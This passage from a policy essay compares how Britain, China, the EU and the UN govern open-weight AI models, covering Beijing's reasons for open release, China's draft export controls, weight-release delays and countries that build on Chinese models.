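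This approach leaves researchers and small companies free to use open models. It also improves defences against ordinary hackers and attacks that use closed models, so it is useful even if the forecasts are wrong. But warnings don't help organisations that cannot afford to act on them, and they can arrive late. AISI published its comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 nearly five weeks after Moonshot AI released the weights.

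Britain has been more willing to legislate on sexual images of children. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed making it an offence to possess, make or distribute an AI model adapted to produce them, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence applies to anyone who holds the altered model, so it can cover private copies that are beyond the developer's control. This approach suits models built for a single criminal purpose, but a similar offence would be much harder to write for a general model that helps both hackers and security staff.

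### Why Beijing supports open models

The Chinese government supports open-weight models even though it controls information tightly and nobody can withdraw the models after release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) attribute this support partly to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense, and lets Chinese chip makers adapt their products to run them.

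Officials also see open weights as a form of security. A ministry, bank or army that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no company can cut off its access. The sudden shutdown of two Claude models in June 2026 showed foreign customers that they could lose access to models they don't hold themselves.

Open models also help China win influence abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body based in Shanghai that promises developing countries access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, has argued that countries that adopt Chinese models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards.

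Companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. Luong describes a loop in which low prices and open release attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that Z.ai's main model was closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders. He added that a Chinese company has to release open models to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

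### From guidance towards limits

China's binding rules on generative AI date from 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China, whether the model is open or closed. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing for unexpected abilities. The rules do little to protect people abroad from attackers who use a Chinese model.

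Guidance on open models is softer. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, recommends that developers work more closely with open-source communities. According to Tse and colleagues, it wants clearer rules on disclosing risks, a definite list of prohibited uses and clearer security obligations.

Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits. At a meeting that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

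| Kind of open technology | Proposed control |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files information with regulators |
| Strategic and frontier | A security assessment and export controls |
| Core technology that affects national security | No open release, or only a limited one under strict control |

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer flaws would cover nearly every leading model of 2026, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

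These proposals come from academics, but by late July an account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The announcement left open whether a future law would limit publishing weights.

Not everyone in the industry thinks limits are necessary. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little. The engineer reasoned that few people have enough computing power to threaten China with them, and that the United States has enough but already has better models. This may be true of threats to the Chinese state, but attackers need only a few rented servers to threaten a company.

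### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Some exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, and the public had until November 15 to comment on the draft.

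The strictest category in China's draft export controls is a ban. According to the state newspaper Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software flaws. DIGITIMES's analysis, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), also lists top-ranked general models among the targets.

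The Chinese draft would control the AI technology itself. It exempts APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so DeepSeek and Alibaba could go on selling their services abroad. The American order on Claude did the reverse, cutting off foreigners' access to a service.

The effect on open weights is harder to predict. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, and the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain. They would therefore matter only when a developer first uploads a model. Officials could refuse a licence or delay the release if they treat uploading a top-ranked model as an export of restricted technology, but little will change if they routinely approve such requests.

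One of the ministry's stated reasons was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. It may also want to stop competitors from copying China's best technology, since the same draft restricts solar panels and medical treatments, where hacking is not the concern. In July, officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to Cheung and Wang, the officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Beijing probably has both motives, and the exemption for online services suggests that it does not want safety measures to hurt exports.

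### Are Chinese developers becoming less open?

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026, compared with three days for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai's delay looks less unusual because Moonshot AI also releases weights after launch. Kimi K3's weights came out 11 days after the model launched, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's came out after 12. Such a delay can be purely commercial, because customers who want the new model have to pay its developer until other hosts can run it. Z.ai's delay was a safety measure because selected security partners got the model first. Outside testers can also use a commercial delay, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3.

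In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled the best American models, but did not release the weights. The launch came a month after the draft export controls, but Alibaba's history suggests the decision was about money rather than obedience or caution. It had kept Qwen 3 Max closed long before the draft, and Chinese media reported in January 2026 that its engineers wanted to release weights in full, while managers cared more about income from the API. ByteDance has always kept its main Doubao models closed.

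Keeping a model closed for commercial reasons can still improve safety. A closed Qwen4-Max lets Alibaba ban abusers and fix faults. But a company that closes one model for profit may open the next for the same reason, so outsiders cannot rely on it to keep its models closed as they could rely on a published safety rule.

Analysts disagree about whether China's models will stay open. *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicts that the country's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have expected a crackdown since DeepSeek's R1, but open releases have continued. In July, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency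 response (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

Events in the autumn support Webster's view so far. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, while the draft controls were still open for public comment, and nobody stopped it. The company had removed some hacking material from the training data, so Chinese developers may be weakening a model's most dangerous skills instead of withholding the model. Fedasiuk's prediction concerns stronger models than this one, and the final rules could still prove it right.

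### Countries that build on Chinese models

CNAS's October 2026 analysis *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft controls as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. It considers what such a shift would mean for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on a foreign power.

Many governments have a stake in the answer. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of the projects are language models, and 40 of those disclose how their developers built them. Of these 40, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four did both, so more than half depend at least partly on someone else's open weights. Some prominent models they build on are Chinese. Singapore's national programme, for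 example, built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen.

*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) argues that African developers choose a model for practical reasons: whether they can afford it, get access to it and decide for themselves how to use it. An article in Lawfare accepts that developing countries have good reasons to adopt Chinese models but compares the offer to China's earlier telecommunications projects. It argues that the free model gives a Chinese supplier a way into the country, which then needs costly chips, data centres and other parts.

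If Beijing stopped the release of new models, countries could keep using the ones they had. But Singapore's developers would have no stronger Qwen to build on, and their model would fall further behind each year. They could switch to a weaker American or European open model, pay for a foreign service, or spend far more on training their own. A government can reduce this danger by keeping its own data and tests separate from any one model, so that switching is cheaper.

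*Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CFG, warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it replaced American services with Chinese open models without careful thought. If China limited the release of its models, there would be fewer dangerous models but also fewer useful ones, and countries that cannot train their own would lose the most.

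### The United Nations

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has treated the spread of AI as a question of international security. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a two-phase project. Researchers would first map how malicious people could get hold of AI capabilities, then judge whether existing non-proliferation and arms control agreements could help.

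*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published on November 17, focuses on open models. It examines the growing risk that they will spread among malicious non-state actors (terrorists, armed groups and criminals) and why policy has not kept pace.

Arms control agreements are poorly suited to open-weight models because most bind governments and cover objects that inspectors can find and count, whereas a criminal group can copy a model without leaving a trace. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, is more relevant because it requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors and to control the materials for making them. Governments could use that duty to justify checks on laboratory suppliers and DNA orders. The resolution would be much harder to apply to an AI model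 that people can use for everyday tasks such as writing letters as well as for virology.

A second UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the science. The General Assembly created it in 2025, with 40 experts and no power to make rules. According to Tse and colleagues, the panel's preliminary report stresses the urgency of managing abilities that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and describes shared, standardised risk thresholds as urgently necessary. There are no agreed thresholds for open models, although Concordia AI and Z.ai have tried to propose some in their framework.

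Governments have found it easier to agree on the benefits of openness. The declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI for the public good. It had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues point out that the declaration did not distinguish the most advanced models from the rest.

### Duties before release, after release and across borders

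The four approaches act at different moments and on different people.

| | Before the weights are public | After the weights are public | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Testing, risk reduction and notice to the Commission, for models with systemic risk | Incident reports; the Commission can order a withdrawal, but not of private copies | Applies to any model offered in the Union, though a fine may be hard to collect |
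| Britain | No duty; some developers agree to tests | AISI tests and public warnings | No duty, but AISI can test any published model |
| China | Possible licensing under the October draft | The draft exempts technology already in the public domain | Rules on public services apply only to services in China |
| United Nations | None | None | Recommendations to governments |

Most of the binding duties apply before release, because a developer can still decide against releasing the model then. Mistakes at this stage are also the most serious. If the Commission overlooks a dangerous model because its training compute fell below the threshold, the later duty to report incidents cannot make up for the mistake.

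No government outside China can reliably stop a Chinese developer from first uploading a model. The EU can threaten a fine, but Beijing can forbid the upload and has direct power over the people involved. China's draft export rules could therefore affect the supply of strong open models more than the AI Act does, even though safety is only one of the draft's aims. Beijing has no such power over Amazon or Meta, so a Chinese limit would work better if Washington adopted a similar one.

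The two governments took a first step in September 2026, when they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. If testers in one country found a dangerous ability in a model that a company in the other country was about to publish, officials could use the channel to ask for a delay.
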